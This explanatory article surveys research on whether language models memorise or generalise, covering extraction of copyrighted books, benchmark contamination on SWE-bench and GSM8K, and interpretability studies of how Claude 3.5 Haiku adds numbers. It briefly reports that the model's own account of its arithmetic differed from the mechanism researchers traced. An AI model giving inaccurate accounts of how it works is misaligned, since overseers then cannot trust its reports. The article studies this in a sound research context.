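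Researchers recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent with Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent with GPT-4.1. These figures are not a ranking of how much each model memorised, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have stored more than it produced.

Harry Potter was again an extreme case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of three other books, two of them out of copyright, but most of the attempts on copyrighted books recovered no more than 10 per cent of the text.

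### How long a match has to be

Short matches prove much less. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* gave models further training on novels, then asked them to write passages from other books based on detailed summaries. It reported that up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book's words appeared in at least one match, but it counted matches of only five words. Cooper (September 2026), one of the researchers behind both book studies, argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this figure is not valid evidence of memorising, and that researchers normally require matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

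The problem is worse because the models wrote 100 versions of each excerpt. Suppose a model that has never seen the book has a 2 per cent chance of using a certain five-word phrase each time it writes from the summary. The chance that the phrase appears in at least one of 100 versions is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. The summaries also follow the original closely, which makes such matches more likely.

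Cooper accepts that the same paper found real copies hundreds of words long, so the dispute is about how much of each book the models had memorised. He also objects that the paper lacks control experiments, although its current version reports some.

Computer code is so repetitive that even longer matches can be misleading evidence of memorisation. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters completed 1.6 per cent of Python functions from its training data almost word for word. A reference model without the same exposure to them did so for 1.2 per cent. Only 0.5 per cent of the functions were reproduced by the first model but not by the reference model.

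### Test questions in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. It is a particular risk for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test that OpenAI released in 2024. Its 500 tasks are real bugs from 12 public software projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests. The original fixes are public, so a model may have trained on them.

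OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three models from different companies, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have given them away in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the clearest cases for leaks.

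OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. One task requires a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the task description. A programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail the test, while a model that had memorised the original fix could supply the name.

These flawed tasks make up about 16 per cent of the full test, so a model that had not seen the repairs was unlikely to score above 84 per cent, however well it programmed. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. The audit shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not estimate how much this raised their scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed".

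OpenAI recommended switching to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. It withdrew that advice in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the new test's tasks were also broken. The best models were by then passing 80.3 per cent of all the tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests too lenient to catch an incomplete repair. Where the tests are too strict, a model can pass only by guessing luckily, having a good sense of the project's conventions or remembering the original repair.

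### Altered questions

Researchers can also look for memorised answers by writing new questions of the same kind. GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private.

The comparison is valid only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. When people had to pick the one new problem out of a group of five, they were right 22 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

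Scores fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. Models that gave the original questions a higher probability tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorised those questions. But even these models could solve many of the new problems, while a lookup table of the original questions could not have solved any. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points and still got more than half of the new problems right.

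The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Their developers may have kept the test questions out of the training data, or the models may have learned arithmetic well enough not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap between its scores on the two sets. The company seems unlikely to have kept the test questions out of the training data for that model alone.

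In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems by changing the names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the altered ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65 per cent.

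GSM-Symbolic suggests that language models imitate steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning, but its evidence does not establish this. Part of that evidence is that a model's score could vary by 12 to 15 points between versions of the paper's maths test. Random slips would produce a similar spread. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions will typically be about 18 points apart.

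The fall in scores after adding an irrelevant clause is more informative. A model may have learned to use every number in a school problem, because that is nearly always correct in its training data. This rule works on new problems of the usual kind but fails when a number is irrelevant, so it is a shortcut rather than a memorised answer.

Both studies describe models from 2024, and even then GPT-4o scored almost as well on the altered problems as on the originals. By June of that year, the best models scored over 95 per cent on GSM8K, so tests at this level can reveal little difference between newer models.

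### New games and open problems

Harder tests are designed to avoid familiar questions. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. At release, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up.

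A stored list of moves is of little use in an unfamiliar game, so a high score on one is much better evidence of generalising than a high score on a public set of questions. Developers can still train their models on similar games, which may explain part of the improvement. The score shows that a model can handle new games of this type, but not how different a game can be before the model fails.

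Open problems in mathematics are a stronger test of generalisation, because they have no known answers to memorise. Epoch AI's FrontierMath tests include 68 open Erdős problems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved two within a fixed budget.

A model that solves an open problem may still have read about every method it needed. A problem can stay open because few people have worked on it, or because the useful technique belongs to another branch of mathematics. A model trained on both branches might solve it by combining known results. Applying a known method to a new problem is still generalising, but solving an open problem does not show that the model invented a new method. It does show that the model did not recall the solution, provided nobody had published one. Occasionally a problem listed as open turns out to have a forgotten solution in an old paper.

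### How a model adds two numbers

For some tasks, a perfect score on every possible question would not show whether a model had memorised the answers. There are only 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, for example, and a large language model has ample room to store them all. Because the size of the space does not rule out memorisation here, researchers have to look at how the model produces its answers.

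In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They found two paths that run in parallel:

1. **Estimating the size.** One path combines the approximate sizes of the two numbers and concludes that the sum is somewhere around 92.
2. **Looking up the last digit.** The other path uses only the final digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

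The model then combines the two results. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only one of them ends in 5, so the answer is 95.

The second path works like a lookup table with 100 entries, one for each pair of final digits. Each entry helps with 81 of the 8,100 sums. In terms of Levesque's summation room, the model combines a very short book of stored answers with a procedure for applying them. The same entries are active outside ordinary sums, for example when the model predicts the year of a journal article from its volume number.

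When asked how it found the answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of adding the final digits and carrying the one. Its explanation of arithmetic evidently came from a different source than its ability to do arithmetic. The tracing method relies on a simplified copy of the model and may miss other paths, so the mechanism it identified is probably incomplete.

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found a less orderly mechanism in several open models. Much of the models' arithmetic depended on a small share of their units, each of which responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and favours answers that fit it. For 36 + 59, one unit might favour answers in the nineties, another odd numbers and a third multiples of five. No single rule gives the answer, but 95 is the only number that satisfies all three.

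The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", and concluded that the models neither memorise the sums nor follow a proper algorithm. The heuristics can handle sums that were not in the training data, but unlike column addition, they are not guaranteed to give the right answer for much longer numbers. The small transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied learned an exact method for its one task. A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text, and a rough method may be enough for most of the sums in that text.

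### Separating recitation from reasoning

In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues tried to separate a model's memorised passages from its general abilities using *loss curvature*, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when its parameters change in a given direction.

Suppose one change to the parameters adds 1 to the error on a single memorised passage and does not affect the other 999,999 examples. The average error rises by a millionth. Another change that adds 0.01 to the error on every example raises the average 10,000 times as much. Directions in parameter space that matter for many examples therefore have higher average curvature than those that store individual passages.

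Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature parts of a language model's parameters. The model lost most of its ability to recite training passages, but it remained almost as good at logical reasoning and at answering questions about a text it was given. It became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a text to consult.

The method separates widely used parts of a model from specialised ones. A rule that the model uses only for sums could also have low average curvature, so the damage to arithmetic does not prove that the model had memorised the answers. The damage is consistent with evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where addition depends partly on a small table that few other tasks use.

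These studies suggest that language models combine many small stored tables with more general procedures. The models rely mostly on storage to recite a famous book or recall an obscure fact, and mostly on general procedures to follow an argument or answer questions about a new text. Arithmetic needs both, and programming probably does too, since a model has to remember the names of existing functions and work out how to use them in new code.

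### A built-in lookup table

Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in January 2026, builds this division into the model. An ordinary transformer has to use several layers to recognise a fixed phrase such as the name of a famous person. Engram adds a large table where the model can look up such phrases directly.

At each point in the text, the model uses the last two or three tokens to look up entries in the table. Each entry is a list of numbers learned in training. The model weights each entry according to the wider context and adds it to its own calculation. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of three, too many for each to have its own entry, so different sequences sometimes share one.

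Such short sequences recur even in new writing, so an entry learned from one document can help with many others. Like the last-digit table for addition, Engram's table stores small pieces that the rest of the model can reuse.

DeepSeek's researchers compared models with the same total number of parameters and the same amount of calculation per token. The models that did best had some of their parameters in the table and the rest in ordinary processing. Scores on reasoning tests improved at least as much as scores on factual questions, where a table would be expected to help most. The researchers' explanation is that the table saves the early layers from reconstructing common phrases, which leaves more of the network free for other work.

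They also switched off the table in a trained model. The model then failed most of the factual questions it had previously answered, but kept most of its ability to understand a passage it was given.
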